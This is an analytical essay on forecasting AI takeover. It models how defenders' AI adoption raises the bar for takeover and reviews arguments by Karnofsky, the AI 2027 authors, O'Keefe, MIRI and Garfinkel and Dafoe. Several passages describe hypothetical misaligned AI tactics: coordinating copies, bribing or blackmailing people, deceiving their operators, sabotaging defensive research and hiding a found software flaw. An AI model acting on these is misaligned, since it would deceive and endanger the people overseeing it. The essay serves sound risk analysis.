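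Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training and f improves over time. As f improves, reaching a given p takes less money, which they call the access effect, and a given i buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

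In the paper's example, three developers have fixed budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. A new capability requires a certain level of performance. As f improves, the large investor reaches that level first, then the company, and finally the individual. But the improvement that lets the individual train last year's best model also lets the large investor train a better one, so the large investor stays ahead.

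This picture makes three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. Budgets change, and the leaders' have grown fastest. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep their best algorithms to themselves, and both facts widen their lead. But developers can also use models they didn't train, by paying for access to someone else's, downloading one whose weights are public, or stealing one, so capabilities can spread faster than training costs fall.

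How far downloadable models trail closed ones is a rough measure of the lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best downloadable models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026. The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train on.

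These figures are not estimates of L. A bank that pays for a closed model can use it on the day of release but may take two years to build it into its security. A ministry that runs only downloadable models, to keep its data in-house, starts several months later and has the same work to do.

The lead can disappear if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending barely improves them. Pilz and colleagues point out that at a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the followers catch up.

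In the model, a ceiling can prevent AI from crossing the threshold or reverse a crossing. Under steady growth with k = 0.5 and L = 1, AI would cross the threshold in year 8, at 16 doublings.

- If AI stalls at 14 doublings, in year 7, it never gets there. Defenders absorb the final year of progress and the bar comes to rest at 16.
- If it stalls at 17, it crosses the bar in year 8 but the bar overtakes it in year 9, so there is a one-year window without any jump.
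- If it stalls above 18, the window stays open.

Pilz and colleagues think ceilings weaken defence, because they mostly consider cases where leading developers use their better models to protect everyone from weaker models used carelessly or maliciously. At a ceiling, the leading developers lose that advantage, although they can still run more copies. But when the strongest AI is itself the possible attacker, a ceiling helps the defenders by removing its lead.

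The model holds k constant, but the paper also gives two reasons why k might fall as AI approaches the threshold. If the most advanced models are hard to control, they will be hard to use for defence. Some cyber defences may also need permission to act on sensitive networks in real time with no human in the loop, which the paper notes would create risks of its own.

### What the model leaves out

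The model represents capability as one number, but METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A range of three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, or five years of progress at g = 2.

The routes to takeover also have different thresholds, which may rise at different speeds. Suppose that taking over through computer networks needs 8 doublings today, with k = 0.75, while a route through biology needs 12, with k = 0. AI would cross the biology threshold in year 6 and the network threshold in year 16, so the biology route would set the forecast date even though it looks harder today.

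Defenders also lag by different amounts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) predicts that leading companies will adopt AI for cyber defence fairly readily, because they have strong incentives to, and that government agencies will be slower because of bureaucracy and security checks before deployment. It also lists unclear regulation and distrust of AI as obstacles. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that do not bear all the harm from attacks they fail to stop. The balance between AI attack and AI defence hardly affects what these organizations do, so giving them more time may not help. If a takeover plan requires something that one of them runs, that organization's lag matters rather than the average.

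Even a very short lag can matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, and the remaining lag was the time it took to ship them to users.

B and k are also uncertain, and using their averages can mislead. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The average, 0.5, gives year 8, but AI has a one-in-three chance of crossing the bar in year 4 and a one-in-three chance of never crossing it. A government that prepared for year 8 would be four years late if AI crossed the bar in year 4. A range of dates with a probability for each would be more useful than a single date.

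Measuring capability in doublings is also a choice. Lewis points out that if time horizons were themselves an even scale of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. In doublings, that step is a little over one. Changing the scale doesn't change the crossing date, because it converts the AI's level and the threshold in the same way. But k, the share of each AI gain that passes through to the threshold, has a definite meaning only once the scale is fixed. With k = 0.5, an AI that goes from 1 to 16 times today's level raises the threshold from 256 to 1,024 times that level. The threshold has risen half as much as the AI in doublings, but in multiples of today's level it has risen by 768 and the AI by 15.

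An AI might also lower the threshold by its own efforts, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats as a separate path from people granting it too much. A negative k covers only the effects of adoption. An AI's own efforts depend on the newest model, so they needn't wait for adoption.

Finally, some defences don't depend on adopting AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts society's responses into avoidance, which prevents dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, defence, which blocks or limits the initial harm, and remedy, which reduces the damage afterwards. Controls on laboratory equipment, which Pilz and colleagues mention alongside DNA screening, could stop someone from making a pathogen even if any chatbot could explain how. A measure like this that directly raised the bar by two doublings would delay the crossing by one year if the bar were otherwise fixed,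 by two years if k = 0.5, and by five if k = 0.8. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* predicts that some adaptation will happen by default, but argues that enough of it will take deliberate action and considerable investment.

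## Forecasts that hold the threshold fixed

Some of the best-known arguments for AI takeover compare future AI with roughly today's world. This amounts to setting k to zero in the model above. Some people who make these arguments have reasons for thinking that adoption won't help defenders, and those reasons are better than the comparison alone suggests.

### Three hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat all of humanity combined. He assumed for the sake of argument that the world's AI systems, for whatever reason, worked together to overthrow humanity, and asked whether they could win.

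Earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence with better plans and weapons than any human could devise. Karnofsky thought AI of about human ability would be enough, because there would be so much of it. Suppose that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. (He adapted these figures from a report by Cotra, for an AI arriving around 2036.) The computing power that trained the model could then run it for

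10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is 300 million copies working for a year each, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number might soon reach billions.

People could respond by switching off the servers, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting property for them, or trick the company that owns their servers into thinking the AIs were hard at work. From there they could build robots and weapons until attacking the site was not worth the losses, as is true of attacking many small countries today.

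Karnofsky argued that a balance of power among the many companies and governments that have AI doesn't protect us if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

This answer is right if the AIs are all on one side, but their large numbers aren't evidence that they would be. If 300 million rogue copies face three billion loyal ones, the rogue copies are outnumbered ten to one. The main reason to expect coordination is that models trained alike may have the same flaws. But even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance when control of the world is at stake.

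Karnofsky's comparison also sets AI from 2036 against the armies, workforce and computer security of 2022. He assumed that computer systems would still have many vulnerabilities, although defenders would by then have had 14 years of improving AI to look for them.

Karnofsky considered adoption mostly as a help to the attacker. He expected companies to put AI throughout the economy, perhaps in charge of robots and weapons, which would leave the AIs with less to seize. He thought a cautious world might be even more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would find plenty of idle hardware and few competitors for it. The first point follows from his premise. If every AI is hostile, adopting AI strengthens the attacker, and k is negative. If a good share of AI is loyal, k could be positive, but we can't tell from his argument how large that share would be.

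### Defenders in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain's AI and the AI of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are both misaligned. The two AIs make a deal, and the resulting AI kills almost everyone by about 2030, starting with a biological weapon.

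In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with medicine that good ought to be much harder to kill with a disease. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

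Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, saw no contradiction. As he recalled, the scenario didn't specify what happens to everyone else's capabilities, but he pictured the leading companies absorbing their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business during 2028. In his picture, wonderful technologies appear, but almost all come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, whose goals don't include defending anyone.

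He agreed that a rival company with a loyal superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack in time, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. A six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. Even if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, at least one of them would need a loyal AI, and he expected the extra work of making an AI loyal to set a company back by more than three months.

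The advantage from a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than that, the leader pulls further ahead. An AI six months ahead of its rival is twice as capable if capability doubles twice a year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles twelve times a year.

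The researcher Tom Davidson was less worried about the lead. He argued that a takeover and the building of physical infrastructure would both take years, so defenders could probably tolerate being six months behind. This is persuasive if the AI has to build an army of robots first, but much less so if the decisive step is a few weeks of hacking or a virus made in an existing laboratory.

Kokotajlo also argued that an AI people trust could sabotage defensive research by running an impressive programme that neglects the few projects that would stop it. Davidson suggested a check: ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, compare their list with the AI's, and treat good ideas missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo thought employees would never agree on what an omission meant, because poor judgement would look the same as sabotage. Davidson himself doubted that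 a company in OpenBrain's position would go to this much trouble.

The threshold in AI 2027 stays low because a hostile AI controls what defenders can adopt. This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that the leaders absorb their rivals, that no loyal AI is close behind, and that nobody catches the sabotage in time. Kokotajlo also conceded to Buterin that real events would probably be messier than a single clean strike, and that longer timelines would leave more time to develop and deploy defences.

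Timelines have lengthened somewhat. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take place from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

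This correction concerns the speed of AI, but it also affects defenders. If the takeoff lasts 12 months, an organisation with a one-year adoption lag gets no benefit from it until it is over. If it lasts 18 months, the same organisation is using the results of the first six months by the end. That may not be enough to matter, because most of the gains in a takeoff may come late.

### Rifles and presidents

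The writer Maxwell Tabarrok uses the assassination of presidents to illustrate his general criticism of forecasts like these. Nineteenth-century guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close. With a modern rifle, an assassin can shoot from half a kilometre away. Someone who knew only about the rifles would predict many more assassinations. That prediction fails because the Secret Service responded by putting presidents in armoured cars and behind bulletproof glass.

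Tabarrok compares this with the old forecasts that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use vegetable oil for $150 will switch, so its costs go up by $50 rather than $100. The rise in the oil price is only an upper limit on what the shortage costs. In the same way, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any protection that costs less than its carriers are worth rather than lose them all.

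A reader objected that this assumes the conclusion, because the rifle example works only if protection is possible and affordable. There may be no glass thick enough to stop some future weapon, or the glass may cost so much that people give up whatever they were protecting. Another reader added that attackers and defenders stay in balance when weapons change slowly compared with the time defenders need to adapt, but that a large, sudden change can let one side win outright.

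The history of presidential security supports both Tabarrok and his critics. In 1963 Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy with a rifle as he rode in an open car. The Secret Service then added armour and a permanent roof to the presidential limousine, so defenders did adapt, but too late to save Kennedy. The United States had a vice-president ready to take over, whereas a civilisation that loses control of the world may have no second chance.

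Cullen O'Keefe made a similar point in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to a post in which Tabarrok found no long-run trend in the rate of war deaths. O'Keefe doubted that death rates measure the offence-defence balance. Where defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Territory may be a better measure, and its long-run trend favours conquerors. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, and O'Keefe was 99% confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%.

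His main reply is that takeover requires only a temporary advantage. Many states have conquered or wiped out their neighbours while they were ahead, and losing that advantage later did not help the defeated. Attackers who expect to lose their lead also have an incentive to strike quickly.

O'Keefe gave a further reason why an AI might escape the usual balance. A state that invents a terrible weapon must also invent a defence, because its enemies may copy the weapon. An AI that made the air unbreathable wouldn't need a defence, since it doesn't breathe. This is a good reason not to infer too much about AI from wars between humans. But the argument holds only if the AI no longer depends on human workers, as O'Keefe acknowledged, and that may be a much higher threshold than the ability to kill.

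O'Keefe's historical examples show that brief advantages can be decisive, but not how often, and many would-be conquerors have failed. His argument doesn't require a fixed threshold, though. A five-month danger window is long enough if an AI can take over in four months. Tabarrok may be right that defenders catch up in the long run, and O'Keefe may also be right that they could lose before then.

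### Superintelligence against any defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold that the threshold hardly matters, because superintelligence would pass it however high it was. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome. The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans.

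Speed matters to them for a different reason. It determines how soon people must act. Small changes can have large effects. A harmless lump of uranium can become explosive if the number of new neutrons each neutron produces rises from slightly below one to slightly above it. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and have much the same parts. Since nobody knows what made humans so much more capable, nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar change.

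Another page, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, explains why defenders might gain little from being numerous and rich. Raising a person takes decades, but a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it has. The page estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at a time in August 2025. An AI that could take over with a million copies would therefore soon have them. It also would not have to build its own industry, because it could take control of existing computers, factories and DNA laboratories. On this view, economic growth helps the attacker as well as the defenders.

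The claim that speed doesn't matter can be true even if the threshold rises. In the formula of the previous section, AI always crosses the threshold eventually if k is below one and progress never stops, whether that takes four years or forty. The claim fails if k reaches one, if AI hits a ceiling, or if people use the extra years to halt development or learn how to make AI loyal. The "us" in "surpasses us" is also ambiguous, since it could mean people as they are now or people who have had strong AI for several years.

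MIRI made much the same case in a shorter online essay, and a critic objected to it on this point. If AI about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security existed for several years before anything wildly better, superhuman AI would arrive in a world very different from ours. The critic thought that a three-year period of this kind would make it much harder to judge whether takeover is likely and, after working through the case, estimated that takeover would be about a third as likely. That is one person's estimate, but the criticism doesn't depend on it. If MIRI expects such a period, its argument ought to cover it. The critic compared the omission to warning that America will be invaded from the east without knowing which coast the enemy will choose.

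One defender of the essay replied that guesses about what happens between now and superintelligence deserve little confidence, and that most hopeful stories about the period sound wild. Another said that slow progress doesn't remove the central problem, and compared it to raising a dragon in your city. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow, everything you learned while it was small has to work on the first try once it can burn the city down. Of two dozen differences between a safe AI and a dangerous one, you might spot 12 in early tests and predict six more, but the remaining six could still kill you.

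The critic accepted that the two situations differ and that no test removes all the risk. But a difference alone doesn't show that the lessons won't carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Anyone who thinks they won't has to say which difference would prevent it, and why.

The adoption argument depends on whether AI is loyal, which is the subject of the dispute about dragons. If the human-level AI of those three years is loyal, it can spend them strengthening defences such as computer security and air filters, raising the takeover threshold. If it is secretly hostile, people will have given it three years of access. The same three years could therefore make takeover either less likely or more likely, and neither side of the exchange has shown how to tell which in advance.

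### Whether defenders have time to adopt

A more modest defence of holding the threshold fixed is that it will barely rise in the time left. If takeover becomes possible next year and most organisations need two years to adopt anything new, they will face it with more or less today's defences.

The first half of this is right. With steady growth and a pass-through of 0.5, a rising threshold doubles the wait, but that only turns six months into a year. Someone who thinks the danger is months away can ignore adoption without being far wrong about the date, although the extra six months might still be very valuable.

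Slow adoption is a weaker reason to hold the threshold fixed, because the threshold will still rise unless adoption stops altogether. An organisation that is two years behind now uses the AI of late 2024, and in two years it will use the AI of late 2026. If AI has been improving at two doublings a year and half of each gain goes into raising the threshold, that change alone will raise it by two doublings, even if nobody trains another model.

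Surveys suggest that many people use AI but few use it much. Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) show that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, while its growth has slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees. A Gallup survey reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that 16% of employees use AI at work every day.

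Another survey shows that much of this use is shallow. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% the previous November. This use accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2% of hours. Over those six months, the share of workers using AI rose by about a tenth, while frontier time horizons would have roughly tripled at METR's latest doubling time.

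These numbers seem to support a fixed threshold, because a tool used for 6% of working hours is unlikely to have transformed the world's defences. But a headcount doesn't measure improvement in the tool. Someone who used AI in both November and May counts as one user each time, though the model was probably much better in May.

General use is also a poor measure of defence. Gallup's frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but that doesn't keep intruders out of a power station, and some uses of AI even lower the takeover threshold. The Census figure gives a bakery the same weight as an electricity company. Since the threshold depends on the easiest route to takeover, 90% of businesses could adopt AI without changing it, or a few hundred well-chosen organisations could raise it a lot.

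The figures may understate what defenders gain from AI. If the maker of a web browser uses AI to find and repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including businesses that told the Census they don't use AI. Adoption is highest in the industries that write software, which is mildly encouraging. A more useful survey would measure how quickly operators of critical systems repair known flaws, and how often testers using the newest models still break in.

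Good defences may not appear as soon as they are possible. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. This is only one example. Few customers would have paid for such a product in advance, but that is also true of many defences against AI takeover.

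### Forecasts that expected too little

A forecast that holds the threshold fixed will predict danger too early if the threshold is actually rising. Recently, though, forecasters have made a large error in the other direction by expecting AI to improve too slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

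Mathematics produced the biggest surprises. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, which AI agents had found and a computer had checked. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of the year, and it did so in April.

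In this comparison, AI 2027 predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than most of the cautious forecasts, though many people had dismissed it as wild. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, slightly above its authors' own estimate. None of these scores tests the scenario's assumptions about defenders.

Forecasters also underestimated adoption. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. So AI improved much faster than expected while most of the economy changed little, which is roughly the pattern a long adoption lag would produce.

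Underestimating AI progress and treating the takeover threshold as fixed are errors that can cancel out. Suppose the threshold is eight doublings away, and a forecaster who expects 1.5 doublings a year and a fixed threshold predicts a crossing in 5.3 years. If AI actually gains three doublings a year and the threshold rises by half of each gain, the forecast is right by luck. If the threshold rises by only 0.2 of each gain, the crossing comes in 3.3 years, two years before the forecast date. If it rises by 0.75 of each gain, the crossing takes 10.7 years, more than five years longer than forecast.

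Correcting only one of the errors can therefore make a forecast worse. In the lucky case, a forecaster who learned from Todd that AI was improving twice as fast as expected, but kept the threshold fixed, would shorten the forecast from 5.3 years to 2.7, about half the correct time. Pass-through is harder to check than the speed of AI, which forecasters can now compare fairly easily with published scores, so leaving pass-through at zero is also a guess.

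## Why risk can peak at middling capability

In the examples so far, pass-through is constant, meaning that each doubling of AI capability raises the takeover threshold by the same amount. But when attackers and defenders improve together, attackers may gain more at first and defenders more later, which would make attack easiest at a middling level of capability.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out this pattern mathematically. They asked how the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defend, changes as both sides invest more. They wrote about armies and hackers rather than AI takeover.

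### Measuring the balance

Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S a measure of how well the attack goes, such as the area of land captured. A contest success function gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D).

A and D can stand for money or capability. If a new tool lets a hacker find twice as many flaws in a week, Garfinkel and Dafoe count that as doubled investment, so the function also applies to improvements in AI.

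An older definition, by Sean Lynn-Jones, treats the balance as a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A single ratio implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which is the same assumption as a pass-through of one. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change as spending grows, and they measure the balance in two ways.

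*Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, S\*:

D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}.

A higher number means an easier attack. The denominator is closely related to the takeover threshold B(D).

*Success-from-a-ratio* is the attacker's expected success when the ratio of the two investments is fixed. If the defender invests R\* times as much as the attacker, it is F(D/R\*, D).

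Scaling favours offence if these measures rise as D grows, and defence if they fall. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, they rise at low levels of investment and fall at high ones.

A border wall shows why the level of resources matters. A wall along half the border is of little use because attackers can walk around the end, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, where the French had not extended the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both sides had had twice the resources, the war might have gone noticeably better for the defenders.

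### Ten points on a border

Their model of an invasion makes this precise. Suppose an attacker could strike at any of ten points, at most one unit of troops fits at each, and each defender stops two attackers. Both armies have x units. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts x/10 at every point. The attacker packs a full unit into each of x points, and 1 − 2x/10 of each unit gets through. The total that gets through is

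x(1 − x/5).

That comes to 0.8 units if each army has one unit, 1.2 if each has two or three, and 0.8 again if each has four. If each has five or more, no units get through. At first, bigger armies let the attacker exploit more of the thinly held places, but eventually none are left.

Military analysts had reached similar conclusions. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that an army needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produces the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe also discuss the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies spread false information about where they would land and the Germans had to guard many beaches. The Germans could have held every plausible beach more easily if both sides had had much larger forces, while the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything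 inland if both forces had been much smaller.

### Ten flaws in a program

The software model is simpler, and closer to what AI systems already do. A program has N flaws. The attacker wants "zero days", which are flaws the defender doesn't know about. If the defender finds a flaw, they fix it and the attacker can't use it.

One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none are left. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) flaws and the defender finds min(N, D). The two sides search independently, so the chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying the flaws the attacker finds by this chance gives the expected number of zero days:

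E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort x by the attacker and defender, the expected number of zero days is x(10 − x)/10. The last column of the table shows how much effort an attacker would need to expect one zero day against the same defender.

| Effort on each side | Chance the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker knows | Effort needed for one |
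|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | Impossible |

The attacker does best when each side can find half the flaws. Both sides are equally capable in every row, so a danger window can open even if defenders get every new model on the same day as the attacker. In the earlier example of a burst of progress, by contrast, the window opened because defenders were using old AI.

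The last column is a small version of the takeover threshold. It never falls as defenders improve, but at first it rises much more slowly than their effort. When defenders go from one unit to five, a fivefold increase, the attacker needs only 1.8 times as much effort as before. When they go from five to nine, which is only a 1.8-fold increase, the attacker needs five times as much. In terms of doublings, the pass-through from a small gain is

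k = D / (N − D).

The value of k is 0.11 when defenders can find one flaw in ten, 1 when they can find half, and 9 when they can find nine in ten. Attackers who improve at the same pace as defenders get closer to the threshold while k is below 1 and fall further behind it once k is above 1.

Suppose both sides double their effort every six months and an attack needs one zero day. The window opens when each side reaches 1.13 units of effort and closes about 18 months later, when each reaches 8.87. In a program with 100 flaws, the window would stay open for about 3.3 years.

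A lead for either side changes the height of the peak. The peak doubles to five flaws if the attacker always has twice the defender's effort, and halves to 1.25 if the defender always has twice the attacker's. A head start for defenders, such as the one Anthropic tried to give them by restricting the release of its model Claude Mythos, therefore lowers the peak but doesn't remove it.

### When to expect the pattern

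Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from these cases to any conflict with a set of points that an attacker could exploit. They give four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it can occur without them.

- **Local defence superiority:** if the defender covers a point as fully as possible, the attacker gets almost nothing there.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
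- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point that the defender has covered much less well.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but a worthwhile amount if it succeeds at even one.

The first, second and fourth conditions mean that attacks fail when investment is very high. The third and fourth mean that attacks achieve something before investment gets that high.

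Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and a missile that gets past has a 50% chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten, so the attacker gains whenever both numbers rise equally. To reverse this, the ship would have to fill the air around it with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way and destroy one another. The ship can also carry only a limited number.

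Swarms of defensive drones are more promising, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation plausible in this case but far from certain.

### What the software model leaves out

The model has a single round in which each side searches for flaws once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that extra rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they hadn't explored this in depth. For a takeover, timing within a round could matter a great deal, because an attacker who finds a flaw first may have already taken over by the time the defender finds it.

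The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. If programmers used AI to write so much code that a program always had twice as many flaws as either side could find, the attacker would have x/2 zero days. That number would grow with x, so defenders would never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

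Assuming that the two sides search independently probably makes the peak too high. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, two sides running the same model with the same effort would find exactly the same flaws, and the attacker would have no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this effect might cancel the attackers' initial gain, so they called the short-term impact of automation ambiguous.

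Garfinkel and Dafoe also recognise that their analysis covers only some kinds of technological change. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they distinguish quantitative change, such as building more battleships, from qualitative change, such as inventing a new kind of battleship. The effects of qualitative change are much harder to predict. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire would favour defenders. An AI takeover by a method nobody had thought of would be a qualitative change, which their model does not forecast.

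### Whether takeover fits the pattern

A takeover attempt would almost certainly meet the gap-exploitation condition, since no country guards everything well.

AI takeover meets the aggregative-success condition only in part. A takeover fails if every route is closed, but one unknown flaw in a web browser does not give an AI control of the world. Suppose a plan needs three particular flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability s. The chance that the attacker finds all three and the defender finds none is [s(1 − s)]³. That is 0.07% when s is 0.1, 1.6% when s is 0.5, and 0.07% again when s is 0.9. Needing several flaws makes a single plan much less likely to succeed, but it also makes the peak much sharper. An AI with thousands of such plans could still be almost certain to succeed over much of the middle range.

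Local defence superiority depends on the route to takeover. Fixing a security flaw stops intruders from using it, but officials can still be blackmailed even if they have read about blackmail.

Defensive saturation is the most doubtful. A program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody can list all the routes to takeover, and AI adoption keeps adding new ones. Defenders might block many routes at once by keeping weapons off computer networks or by being able to switch off data centres quickly, but they would still have to block every easy route.

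In the model, the attacker and defender are separate, as they are with ordinary hackers, but in a takeover the attacker may be the same AI that defenders use to look for flaws. If this AI finds all ten flaws in a program but reports only nine and keeps the tenth for itself, better AI will not bring the number of zero days down to zero. Other AIs could check its work, as long as they don't share its goals.

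The rising half of the curve applies to takeover fairly well, but the falling half needs stronger assumptions about loyal AI and a limited number of routes to takeover. In some society-wide models, catastrophic risk also rises and then falls, but for different reasons.

### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote before AI could find many flaws by itself. It now can, so cybersecurity offers an early test.

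Attackers have clearly gained. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 publicly reported software flaws in the first half of the year, on course to roughly double the previous year's total. According to Microsoft, the median time from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack is now under 24 hours. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, describes how AI has sped up the work of intruders once they are inside a network, where finding passwords, moving between machines and copying out data used to take days. Break-ins through applications exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24% of incidents.

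Microsoft's researchers found more speed and scale in this, but no new methods of attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, that is a quantitative change, the kind their model covers.

The gains so far are limited. Microsoft has seen few intrusions run by AI, and people still direct most complex ones. In one laboratory test, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, but the network had no defenders, so the test measured A with D close to zero.

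Defenders are also finding far more flaws. Microsoft fixed 1,413 in its products in October (Harper, 2026, *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening*). A Chinese news story, *微软回应称Win11安全未恶化，只是AI找出了更多漏洞* (IT之家, 2026), reports that Microsoft fixed slightly fewer Windows flaws from January to March than in the same months of 2025. From July to October it fixed 2,495, compared with 362 a year earlier. Nuno Costa, a Microsoft director, said the increase came from AI finding flaws that people might previously have missed, and that Windows had not become less secure.

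Costa may be right, but nobody knows how many flaws Windows has, so the figures don't show what share Microsoft has found. If it were close to finding them all, extra searching should turn up fewer new ones each month. The monthly count was still rising in October, which suggests that Microsoft is not yet close.

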